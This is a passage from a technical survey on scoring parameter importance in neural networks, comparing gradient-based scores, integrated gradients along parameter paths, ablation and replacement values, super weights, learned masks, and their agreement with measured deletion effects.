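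The ratio can give unreliable scores. If the same weight had started at 1.9, its sensitivity would be 6, because the denominator would be only 0.1. If it had shrunk from 2 to 1, its sensitivity would be −0.3, which predicts that deleting it would lower the error. Reed and Marks note that the method needs no separate scoring phase, because training already produces every term in the formula.

Urolagin and colleagues tried the method on a small network for handwritten digits with about 1,500 connections, pruning it every 1,000 passes through the data. After 4,000 passes, they removed 56 connections with sensitivities below 0.0005. The training error rose by 0.073, from 0.028 to 0.101, and test accuracy fell from 77.5% to 70.2%. If the sensitivities were accurate and on the same scale as the error, and the connections did not interact, the error could have risen by at most 56 × 0.0005 = 0.028.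 After further training, the pruned network finished with a test accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 77.1% without pruning. This supports the pruning procedure but not the individual sensitivities, and the study did not compare the method with removing connections at random.

### Synaptic Intelligence

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) uses the same running sum to protect old tasks while a network learns new ones, as elastic weight consolidation does with Fisher information. The credit for parameter i is

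ω_i = −Σ_n g_i(n) Δw_i(n),

which is positive if the parameter's movements reduced the loss. With exact gradients and very small steps, the credits add up to the total fall in the loss during training. With gradients from small batches of examples, the paper warns, they are typically too large.

We can see why from plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter by −η times its batch gradient, where η is the learning rate. Each term in the credit is then η times the squared batch gradient. A batch gradient is the true gradient plus noise, and squaring turns the noise into positive credit. If η is constant, ω_i is η times the running total of squared batch gradients. Adam also averages squared batch gradients, and those averages can stand in for the empirical Fisher. Synaptic Intelligence and Fisher information may therefore have more in common than their derivations suggest.

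To turn a parameter's credit into a penalty on later changes, Synaptic Intelligence divides the credit by the squared distance between the parameter's values before and after the task. The formula in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) adds 0.1 to the squared distance so that the result stays finite for a parameter that ends where it started. If two parameters each account for a fall of 0.2 in the loss, but one moved by 1 and the other by 0.1, their importances are 0.18 and 1.82. Dividing by the squared distance makes sense because the penalty grows with the square of any later movement. Without the added 0.1, and with a penalty strength of 1, moving a parameter all the way back would add a penalty equal to its credit.

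Credits can be negative, for example when a penalty pushes a parameter in a direction that raises the task's loss. The implementation in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) replaces negative values with zero, so that a new task cannot weaken the protection a parameter has from earlier tasks.

### From inputs to parameters

The straight-line formula comes from research on which parts of an input matter. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) kept the parameters fixed and changed the input, for example from a black image to a photograph. The 2016 paper measured how activity inside Inception, an image classifier, changes as a photograph brightens. Activity in the deepest layer had almost reached its final pattern by 60% of full brightness. Gradients at full brightness can therefore miss changes earlier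 on the path. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended the method to hidden units but still changed the input rather than the parameters.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, integrate gradients along a path between two versions of a network that differ only in their parameters. This lets them directly explain how a change in filters alters what the network does, which they argue a path through inputs cannot do.

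### The same total, divided differently

Completeness fixes the total credit for given endpoints, but each parameter's share depends on the path. Suppose the output is f = w_1w_2 and the parameters go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the total credit is 2. The slope of f with respect to w_1 is w_2, and the slope with respect to w_2 is w_1.

| Path | Credit for w_1 | Credit for w_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
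| Raise w_1 first, then w_2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise w_2 first, then w_1 | 2 | 0 |

On the straight line, w_2 averages 0.5 while w_1 rises by 2, so w_1 gets a credit of 1. Similarly, w_1 averages 1 while w_2 rises by 1, so w_2 also gets a credit of 1. If the path instead raises w_1 first, w_2 is still zero during that step, so the output does not change and w_1 gets no credit.

Deleting either parameter lowers the output by 2, so the two effects add up to 4. The extra 2 is the interaction, since each parameter affects the output only when the other is present. A path score has to divide that interaction between them, and the path determines how. The straight line treats the parameters alike here, but the output function doesn't make it the correct path.

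This matters more for scores computed along the training path. Two training runs could reach the same parameters by different routes, perhaps because the examples came in a different order, and the parameters could then receive different credits. The finished models would still be identical, as would the effects of deleting any parameter. Credits along the training path depend partly on the model's history, so we cannot compute them from the finished model alone.

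### When integration leaves the ranking unchanged

For a ReLU network without biases, integrating from zero to a logit gives exactly the same ranking as gradient times weight. Suppose the network has L layers. Multiplying every weight by a positive number α multiplies the signal by α at each layer, and no ReLU unit switches on or off. The logit is therefore homogeneous of degree L:

f(αw) = α^L f(w).

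Differentiating both sides with respect to w_i gives α g_i(αw) = α^L g_i(w), so

g_i(αw) = α^(L−1) g_i(w).

Every slope changes by the same factor along the path. The average of α^(L−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/L, so the score is

w_i g_i / L.

The six-weight network from the previous section has two layers and a logit of 4. Its gradient-times-weight products are 6, −4, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Integrated gradients halve them to 3, −2, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, as completeness requires. Halving every product leaves the ranking of the weights unchanged, so computing integrated gradients with fifty backward passes would give the same ranking as computing gradient-times-weight with one.

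Integration also does not correct the error for the weight of 3, whose deletion switches off unit A. All the weights shrink together along the straight path, and unit A stays on until the end, so the path contains no information about the switch-off that makes the estimate wrong.

Several common features of networks break the result:

- **Biases.** From the second layer onwards, shrinking all the parameters shrinks a bias less than the signal arriving from earlier layers, so units can switch along the path. A bias in the first layer does no harm, because it shrinks at the same rate as the signal.
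- **Softmax.** A probability that depends on one logit, like the spam probability, keeps the same ranking on a single example. A softmax over three or more classes depends on several logits, whose relative influence can change along the path. Attention layers also use softmax inside the network.
- **Normalisation.** Pure rescaling only lowers the degree, so the ranking can survive with a smaller divisor. Most normalisation layers also add learned shifts, which act as biases, and a small constant that prevents division by zero.
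- **Another baseline.** The factor w_i − b_i replaces w_i, and the slopes no longer change in proportion.

Averaging over examples can also change the ranking when the output function is a loss or a probability, because each example has its own scaling factor. Suppose weight A alone produces a logit of 6 for the correct answer on one example, and weight B alone produces a logit of 1 on another. For the loss, gradient times weight has a magnitude of 0.015 for A and 0.269 for B, which ranks B first. Integrated gradients have magnitudes of 0.691 for A and 0.380 for B, which ranks A first and matches the measured effects of deleting each weight. Integration can therefore improve the ranking, but evidence that it does has to come from settings where the ranking could have changed.

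### What the baseline asks

| Baseline | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|
| Zero | How do the parameters share the difference between the trained model and one with no weights? |
| Initial values | Which changes during training account for what the model learned? |
| Earlier checkpoint | Which changes since that checkpoint account for a new ability? |

The choice of baseline can completely change the scores. If the spam neuron had started training at (3, 0) and those initial values were the baseline, w_1 would score zero because it had not moved, while w_2 would score −0.222. Deleting w_1 would still lower the probability by 0.612. When the baseline is the initial values or an earlier checkpoint, any parameter that has not changed since then scores zero, even if it is essential to the model.

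In this example, the score for w_2 equals its exact deletion effect with the sign reversed, because w_2 is the only parameter that moves and its baseline is zero. Karnin started from this integral. Using it for every parameter would require a separate path for each one, which would take more computation than deleting them in turn. A variant called expected gradients averages over several baselines, which avoids relying on a single baseline but mixes comparisons against different ones.

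Xie and colleagues give three conditions for a good baseline network. It should lack the ability under study. It should still produce an image with the same content as its input, or the scores will include changes unrelated to that ability. It should also be close to the target network, so that nothing changes drastically along the path.

### Finding filters for image restoration

To meet these conditions, Xie and colleagues trained a network to enlarge clean images, then fine-tuned it to handle blur and noise as well. They used the earlier network as the baseline and measured slopes at 100 points along the path between the two networks. For each kind of damage, they averaged the absolute scores over many images and subtracted the scores for the other kind. They then reset the highest-scoring 1% of filters to their baseline values. A filter here is one small grid of weights, such as 3 × 3,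 connecting one channel to another.

The table shows how much the reset changed the fine differences between neighbouring pixels in the output (mean squared error, in thousandths).

| How they chose the 1% | Blurry images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over parameters | 6.68 | 6.62 |
| Gradients along a path through inputs | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| Size of the change in weights | 0.18 | 0.49 |
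| Random | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The scores identify filters that matter together, and the distance the weights moved is not enough to find them. But the experiment does not test whether integrating gradients along the path improves the scores. A direct test would compare them with (w_i − b_i)g_i, which uses the same baseline but only the gradient at the trained network, and needs one backward pass instead of 100.

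Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, used similar scores to teach one network a series of restoration tasks. Their baseline network only reproduces its input. For each new task, they briefly trained the whole network, measured slopes at 50 points and added up the absolute scores within each filter. They selected the highest-scoring layers, then filters within them, plus a few filters unlike those already selected. Only the selected filters, 2–3% of the total, changed for the new task.

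They then tested how much each task depends on its selected filters by resetting some of them to the baseline. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is higher when the output more closely matches the correct image.

| Share of all filters reset | Haze, selected | Haze, random | Low light, selected | Low light, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.52 | 20.23 | 20.23 |
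| 0.1% | 23.15 | 26.95 | 19.29 | 20.76 |
| 0.5% | 19.40 | 23.72 | 17.13 | 21.83 |
| 1% | 16.10 | 18.79 | 13.16 | 18.01 |

Resetting the selected 0.1% of filters harms haze removal nearly eight times as much as resetting a random 0.1% (4.37 decibels against 0.57), but at 1% the ratio is only about 1.3. In low light, resetting a random 0.5% of the filters even improves the result by 1.6 decibels. The selected filters are also not specific to one task. Feng and colleagues note that resetting the filters selected for one task can degrade another, and by the tenth task, 88.3% of the selected filters had already been selected.

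On four public benchmarks, the complete method averaged 29.28 decibels with 0.17 million extra parameters, compared with 29.14 for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, with 1.73 million. In a separate three-task test, removing layer selection lowered the average from 35.57 to 35.32 decibels, and removing filter selection lowered it to 35.18. Neither test replaces the integrated gradients with a plain gradient score, so the contribution of the path is again unknown.

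### IGU-LoRA and a test without the path

Cui and colleagues did run such a test on language models. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and learns an update to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The number of columns in the first is the update's rank, which determines how many parameters it adds. An earlier method, AdaLoRA, gives more rank to the matrices that seem more important, using scores based on the absolute value of gradient times weight. IGU-LoRA uses the absolute value of integrated gradients instead. Its baseline is an update of zero, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

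Computing the whole path for every batch would take too long, so IGU-LoRA picks one of 19 interior points at random for each batch and averages the results. It then smooths the scores over time and divides them by a measure of how much they fluctuate. It scores individual entries of the thin matrices, but averages those scores to decide which parts of the update to keep.

Cui and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly.

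| Method | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 80.32 | 33.27 |
| IGU-LoRA without the path | 81.87 | 33.76 |
| IGU-LoRA, path divided into 4 | 82.02 | 33.83 |
| IGU-LoRA, path divided into 10 | 82.14 | 33.95 |
| IGU-LoRA, path divided into 20 | 82.45 | 34.16 |

Removing the path lowers accuracy by 0.58 points on BoolQ and 0.40 on GSM8K, or about 19 questions out of 3,270 and 5 out of 1,319. Dividing the path more finely improves results on both tests, as we would expect if the path helps. But most of the improvement over AdaLoRA remains without the path. On GSM8K, using AdaLoRA's way of combining a score with its uncertainty lowers accuracy by 0.47 points, slightly more than removing the path does.

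The results are medians over five runs, and Cui and colleagues give little usable information about chance variation. They report BoolQ accuracies that differ between runs by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the 0.03 points that one of the 3,270 questions is worth. Training took 0.87 hours, compared with 0.73 for AdaLoRA, so the extra computation is modest.

The formula for a single batch also has the wrong weights. With 20 intervals, the trapezoidal rule gives the interior points 95% of the weight and the two ends 5%, but the printed formula gives the sampled interior point only half. If the code follows the printed formula, the other half goes to the slopes at the pretrained and current models, and the test measures a weaker version of integrated gradients. The proof of the error bound uses the correct weights.

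Cui and colleagues also removed whole updates from the finished model. Removing one that had kept a rank of 10 lowered BoolQ accuracy by 1.30 points, while removing one with a rank of 5 lowered it by 0.05. This supports the allocation of rank between matrices, although the first removal also took away twice as much rank. The experiment does not test the scores of single parameters.

### Intermediate networks that do not work

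An objection to all straight-line paths is that the intermediate networks were never trained. The gradients at those points may come from broken models, and it is not obvious why they should count towards a parameter's importance in the working model.

Swapping the six-weight network's hidden units, along with their weights, gives a second network that computes the same function. For inputs of 0 and 2, both networks output 1, but the network halfway between them outputs 0. For the original inputs of 1 and 2, both output 4, so the scores along the path between them add up to zero. Yet individual weights get scores as large as 4.5 and −4.5, both larger in magnitude than the logit, even though the change leaves the function the same.

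The strength of the objection depends on the baseline. Shrinking a bias-free ReLU classifier towards zero scales all its logits equally, so every network along the path still predicts the same class, but with less confidence. Training paths avoid the objection more directly, because every network on them existed during training. For a straight path, the best reply is Xie and colleagues' third condition, that the baseline should be close to the target.

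The restoration experiments give that reply some support. When Feng and colleagues reset all the selected filters for haze removal, the network returned its hazy input almost unchanged rather than damaging the image. The reset network mixes parameters from the baseline and the target and isn't a point on the line between them, but its output suggests that the two are close enough to combine. A nearby baseline therefore makes the slopes more credible, but the scores then cover only what changed between the two networks.

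## Measured removal as importance: ablation and learned masks

On the removal view, a parameter matters if removing it changes the output. Ablation measures that change directly, so it avoids the approximation errors of derivative-based scores. But the result depends on the value that replaces the parameter and on which other parameters are removed at the same time.

### Replacement values

People usually ablate a weight by setting it to zero, which can exaggerate how much information the weight carries. Suppose a weight of 3 has an input that always lies between 1.9 and 2.1. It adds about 6 to its unit's weighted sum on every example. Deleting the weight removes that 6 and may switch the unit off. If we also add 6 to the unit's bias, the sum changes by at most 0.3. The network's output may depend on the constant 6, but the weight does little to distinguish one example from another.

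Adding the average back is a form of mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average over many examples. Resample ablation instead uses the value from another random example. Both methods are meant for values that vary with the input, such as a unit's output. A weight is the same for every input, so we can only average its contribution, as above.

Another option is to replace the weight with its value from another checkpoint, as Xie et al. and Feng et al. did when they reset filters to their values in a baseline network. The altered network usually stays closer to a working one, but the experiment measures only what changed between the checkpoints, as do integrated gradients from the same baseline.

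Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can damage a model. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training and respond unpredictably. Li and Janson want to measure only the damage from deletion, so they replace the component's value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least, which they find by gradient descent. They call this method optimal ablation.

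No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs and cannot be lower than that of the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond this minimum comes from spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. They ablated whole attention heads, which move information between words, and whole feedforward blocks, which process each word separately. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value on a matching sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement plausible, but for many tasks nobody can construct a suitable matching sentence.

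| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. The correlations are weaker evidence for optimal ablation, because counterfactual ablation is another measure of importance, not a ground truth. But they show that the replacement value can change the ranking of the components as well as the size of their effects.

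Optimal ablation doesn't work for single weights. A weight is already a constant, so the constant that best preserves the model's predictions is its own trained value, and every weight would have an importance of zero. We would have to replace the weight's contribution to its unit with a constant instead.

The spoofing argument is also an objection to removal in general. Deleting a parameter creates a network that training never produced, as does moving along a straight path through parameter space. A large effect may mean that the output depended on the parameter's information, or only that its absence disrupted later layers. This matters less for one weight among thousands feeding a unit than for a whole attention head, because removing the weight usually disturbs the unit very little.

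### Redundant parts and the number of subsets

A part that matters can also have a small removal effect. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the contributions of two parts and each equals 1. The output stays at 1 if we remove either part, but falls to 0 if we remove both. Each part therefore has a single-removal effect of zero and ranks alongside parts that do nothing, so deleting every part with a score of zero would reduce the output to 0.

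One part of a model can also compensate for another even if it contributed nothing before the removal. Suppose the output is a + ReLU(1 − a), with a = 1. The ReLU unit outputs 0, so the whole output comes from a. If we remove a by setting it to 0, the unit outputs 1, so the total doesn't change and the measured effect is zero. If we instead hold the unit at its original value of 0 while removing a, the output falls from 1 to 0, which shows how much a was contributing.

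The right measurement depends on the purpose. For pruning, an effect of zero is the right result, because the pruned network will compensate in the same way. But a researcher who relied on that zero to learn how the network computed this output would overlook the part that produced it.

Finding every backup of this kind means testing every subset of parts. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) points out that this takes 2^n runs for n parts. Testing 20 parts takes about a million runs, and testing 300 takes more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Testing only pairs would still take 4.5 × 10^18 runs for three billion parameters, and it would miss cases where any one of three parts is enough on its own, because removing two of them changes nothing.

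### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, can cripple a language model. In Llama-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, they compared deleting one super weight with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
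|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 largest other weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Super weight deleted, its activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so a ranking by magnitude would not have put it first. Without the super weight, the model gives more probability to common function words and punctuation. When a prompt stated that summer is hot and ended partway through a sentence about winter, the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable word was "the", at 9.0%.

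Yu and colleagues found these weights without testing billions of deletions. Super weights lie in the last matrix of a feedforward block, usually in an early layer. Each output of that matrix is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so if one output and one input are both enormous, the weight connecting them is probably responsible for the large output. A single forward pass is enough to locate both values, and deleting the weight tests whether it is responsible. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. By contrast, most of the critical weights that Datta and colleagues found with gradient times weight were in the last layer, although the two teams studied different models.

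The enormous output, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation, keeps the same size and position through the later layers whatever the prompt, so it acts much like a constant. Deleting the super weight shrinks it by 75%. To test whether this reduction explains the damage, they deleted the weight but restored the activation, and they report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

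That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's reported accuracy equals the original's to two decimal places, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. By either figure, the lost constant accounts for less than half of the damage.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions in five models, using positions they credit to Yu and colleagues. They measured perplexity and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

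| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The measured damage to OLMo-7B depends heavily on the output function. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy fell by only 13 points. To answer correctly, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than each of the other three.

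Subramanian and colleagues also deleted two weights from each of five other models, including two versions of Llama-3.2, and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. Their evidence is weak, because they chose these weights by magnitude rather than by activation spikes, and the Llama-7B result had already shown that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. The five models could still have super weights that nobody has tested.

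Better evidence for exceptions comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In informal tests for a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several of these models for activation spikes and deleted the weights responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studies whole experts and reports that a very small number of them are pivotal to these models.

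Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether the most important weights are the best ones to train. When they trained only the top 100 to 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy fell to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%. They infer that importance and trainability are different properties. But they chose the top weights by magnitude, and Yu and colleagues list only two super weights in this model. The experiment shows that these large weights are hard to train in isolation, but not that most of them would have a large effect if deleted.

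### From gradient attributions to random masks

Most single weights have far smaller effects than super weights, and a network may spread one computation over many weights in several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for better units to remove. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each with one entry for every weight. Removing a component means subtracting its entries from the weights, which can change many weights slightly without setting any to zero.

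The components are trained to satisfy three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. As few as possible should be needed to reproduce the model's output on any one input. Each should also be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few independent directions within each weight matrix.

Finding exactly which components an input needs would take a forward pass for every combination of removed components. Braun and colleagues instead estimate each component's effect on the output by multiplying its entries by the corresponding gradients. This extends gradient times weight from single weights to directions in parameter space. They then keep the k highest-scoring components and train those to reproduce the original output. An error in the first-order estimate can cause lasting errors, because the method may train the wrong components.

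Three of the same researchers, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), soon replaced this step in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write that gradient attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance. They add that each component in the earlier method takes as much memory as the whole network, and that the method finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which researchers would not usually know in advance.

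The new method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a given input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. At each training step, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from complete removal to full strength. If g is 0.8, it stays between 0.8 and 1. The masked network still has to reproduce the original output. A subcomponent is therefore unimportant if we can remove any amount of it, together with any amount of the other unimportant ones, without changing the output.

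There are infinitely many combinations of masks, so the method draws new ones at random for each step. A small network for each subcomponent predicts g from the activity that reaches it. Training penalises both changes in the output and any importance above zero. Without the penalty on importance, the method could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

This definition handles the redundant pair, min(1, a + b). If both importances were zero, the two masks would add up to less than 1 half the time, and the output would fall below 1. The importances have to add up to at least 1 to keep the output at 1 for every draw, so the method avoids the error of single removals, which give both parts zero importance.

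How it divides the importance between them depends on the penalty, which is the sum of g^p over the subcomponents for some power p. If p is 2, the penalty is smallest when each subcomponent has an importance of 0.5. If p is 0.5, the penalty is smallest when one has an importance of 1 and the other 0. If p is 1, every division that adds up to 1 has the same penalty. The network is identical in all three cases, so the individual importances partly reflect the researchers' choice of p.

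Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the known mechanisms of every small network they tested, including two that were too difficult for its predecessor. Some obstacles to using the approach on language models remain. The method finds pieces within single layers, which someone must then group into larger mechanisms, and in these tests the researchers already knew the correct groups.

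Random masks also test some combinations far more often than others. If 100 subcomponents all have an importance of zero, one draw has a 10^−100 chance of reducing every one of them to below a tenth of its strength. A low training loss therefore does not show that we can remove all 100 completely at once. Testing this requires a separate run with every mask at its minimum.

Neither decomposition ranks individual weights. This is partly deliberate, and it is consistent with Matveev and colleagues' finding that redundant directions in parameter space do not align with individual weights.

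### Learning an order of removal

Matryoshka attribution produces a single ranking of a network's parts for a whole task. Arora and colleagues give each part a score s_i, which starts at zero. At every training step they draw a random budget k, the number of parts to keep, and convert the scores into masks:

m_i = σ(s_i + c_k).

Here σ is the logistic function, and c_k is the number that makes the masks add up to k. For example, four parts with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 would have these masks:

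| Budget | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score −1 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

A mask of 1 leaves the part unchanged, a mask of 0 replaces its value with the one it has on a counterfactual prompt, and a mask between 0 and 1 mixes the two values. Arora and colleagues run the masked network, measure its loss and use backpropagation to adjust the scores. Because the budget keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for subsets of every size.

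The final ranking defines a series of nested subsets, like the Russian dolls in the method's name, so it covers only about n of the 2^n possible subsets. Earlier methods for learning masks usually penalised the number of parts kept and needed a separate training run for each size. Arora and colleagues estimate that covering the range of sizes this way takes about 50 times as much computation as their method.

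The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. The scores all start at zero, so every mask has the same value, α = k/n, and every part is the same fraction of the way from its replacement value to its original value. If the parts are parameters, the masked network is a point on the straight line from the baseline to the trained parameters.

Let D_i(α) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask of part i at that point. Raising s_i raises this mask, but c_k must then fall slightly to keep the total at k, which lowers all the masks a little. The derivative of the loss with respect to s_i is therefore

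α(1 − α) × [D_i(α) − average of D_j(α) over all parts].

For a parameter, D_i(α) is its distance from the baseline multiplied by its slope. Integrated gradients average this quantity along the path, and drawing the budget at random averages it over α in the same way. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, in expectation, centred integrated gradients with the path reweighted by α(1 − α), which gives the middle of the path the most weight. Centring subtracts the average over all parts, which does not affect the ranking.

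After this step the scores differ, so the masks do too, and the network leaves the straight line. Later updates then depend on the loss with particular parts mostly removed, which is not measured along that line. In the redundant pair, both parts' scores rise whenever their masks add up to less than 1, because raising either mask then lowers the loss. But exactly interchangeable parts receive identical updates and stay tied, so the ranking gives no basis for choosing which one to keep.

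Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and language model. It scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. The parts in this test were connections between attention heads and feedforward blocks, not weights.

The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts and replaces the rest. It then measures the logit for the right answer minus the logit for the counterfactual one, rescaled so that 0 means every part replaced and 1 means the full model. The score is the area under the curve of this value as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A ranking whose subsets matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many of the subsets favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. A ranking therefore scores higher if it leaves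 out parts that work against the right answer, even though the model uses them.

The comparison also favours Matryoshka attribution because the method trains its masks to maximise the same difference in logits. The gradient methods use that difference as their output function but do not optimise subsets for it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and depends mostly on large subsets, so even a random order earns about 0.25. In a separate experiment on rows of weight matrices, the learned masks preserved unrelated abilities better than the expected-gradients method did.

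They also propose another measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small subsets. On this measure, their method either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the kind of model part. Sampling small subsets more often during training puts the method ahead on compactness but lowers its score on the original measure. The learned ranking therefore depends on how often training samples each subset size, as well as on the loss.

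## How far the rankings disagree

On the nine-weight XOR network, magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete. In larger networks, we can make a finer comparison by measuring how similar two whole rankings are. Most published figures are for filters and feature maps in image networks from 2016 to 2019. There is less evidence on single weights, and little of it includes the oracle ranking.

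### Feature maps in AlexNet and VGG-16

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues tested five image classifiers built on AlexNet or VGG-16. Four had been retrained to recognise birds or flowers, and the fifth classified the general photographs of ImageNet. The researchers removed each feature map in turn and ranked the maps by the absolute change in loss. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this oracle ranking and several scores that take less computation. One of these, the Taylor score, is the first-order estimate with a map's activation in place of the weight. The first table compares maps only with others in the same layer, then averages over layers.

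| Network and data | Magnitude | Mean activation | Optimal Brain Damage | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Taylor score comes first or ties for first every time, but it is far from perfect. For two bell-shaped quantities, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 means about 77% of pairs are in the right order. The averages also hide large differences between layers. In VGG-16 on birds, the Taylor correlation is 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth.

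A different scoring method does best when we rank the feature maps of all layers in one list. Raw scores can be larger in some layers than in others for reasons unrelated to importance, so Molchanov and colleagues also tried dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. This normalisation doesn't change the order within a layer.

| Network and data | Magnitude, raw | Optimal Brain Damage, raw | Taylor, raw | Magnitude, normalised | Taylor, normalised |
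|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Without normalisation, Optimal Brain Damage correlates better with the oracle than the Taylor score does on all five networks, and on VGG-16 with flowers the Taylor ranking is almost unrelated to the oracle. With normalisation, the Taylor score has the highest correlation on the four retrained networks, while magnitude gets worse in every case. Molchanov and colleagues give no normalised figure for Optimal Brain Damage, so we can't tell whether it would have improved too.

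ImageNet is the exception, with raw magnitude reaching 0.67 and the normalised Taylor score 0.55. This may be because AlexNet was originally trained on ImageNet, whereas weight sizes in the retrained networks may still partly reflect the earlier task.

### ResNet-18 and the position of the gate

In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues repeated the comparison on ResNet-18, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They scored whole filters by putting a gate on each filter's output, and their oracle used the squared change in loss. Each ResNet-18 block has two convolutional layers, with a batch-normalisation layer after the first, and they tried the gate both before and after that normalisation layer. The table gives Spearman correlations with the oracle.

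| Score | First convolution, gate after | First convolution, gate before | All layers, gate after | All layers, gate before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Taylor | 0.955 | 0.275 | 0.924 | 0.295 |
| Second-order Taylor | 0.968 | 0.376 | 0.957 | 0.286 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.855 | 0.350 | 0.901 | 0.299 |
| First-order, separate gradient for each example | 0.775 | 0.642 | 0.924 | 0.900 |

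The position of the gate matters much more here than the choice between first- and second-order scores. Moving the gate before the normalisation layer cuts the first-order correlation from 0.955 to 0.275, probably because normalisation cancels most of the effect of rescaling a filter's output. Someone who tested only that position could easily have concluded that gradient scores don't work.

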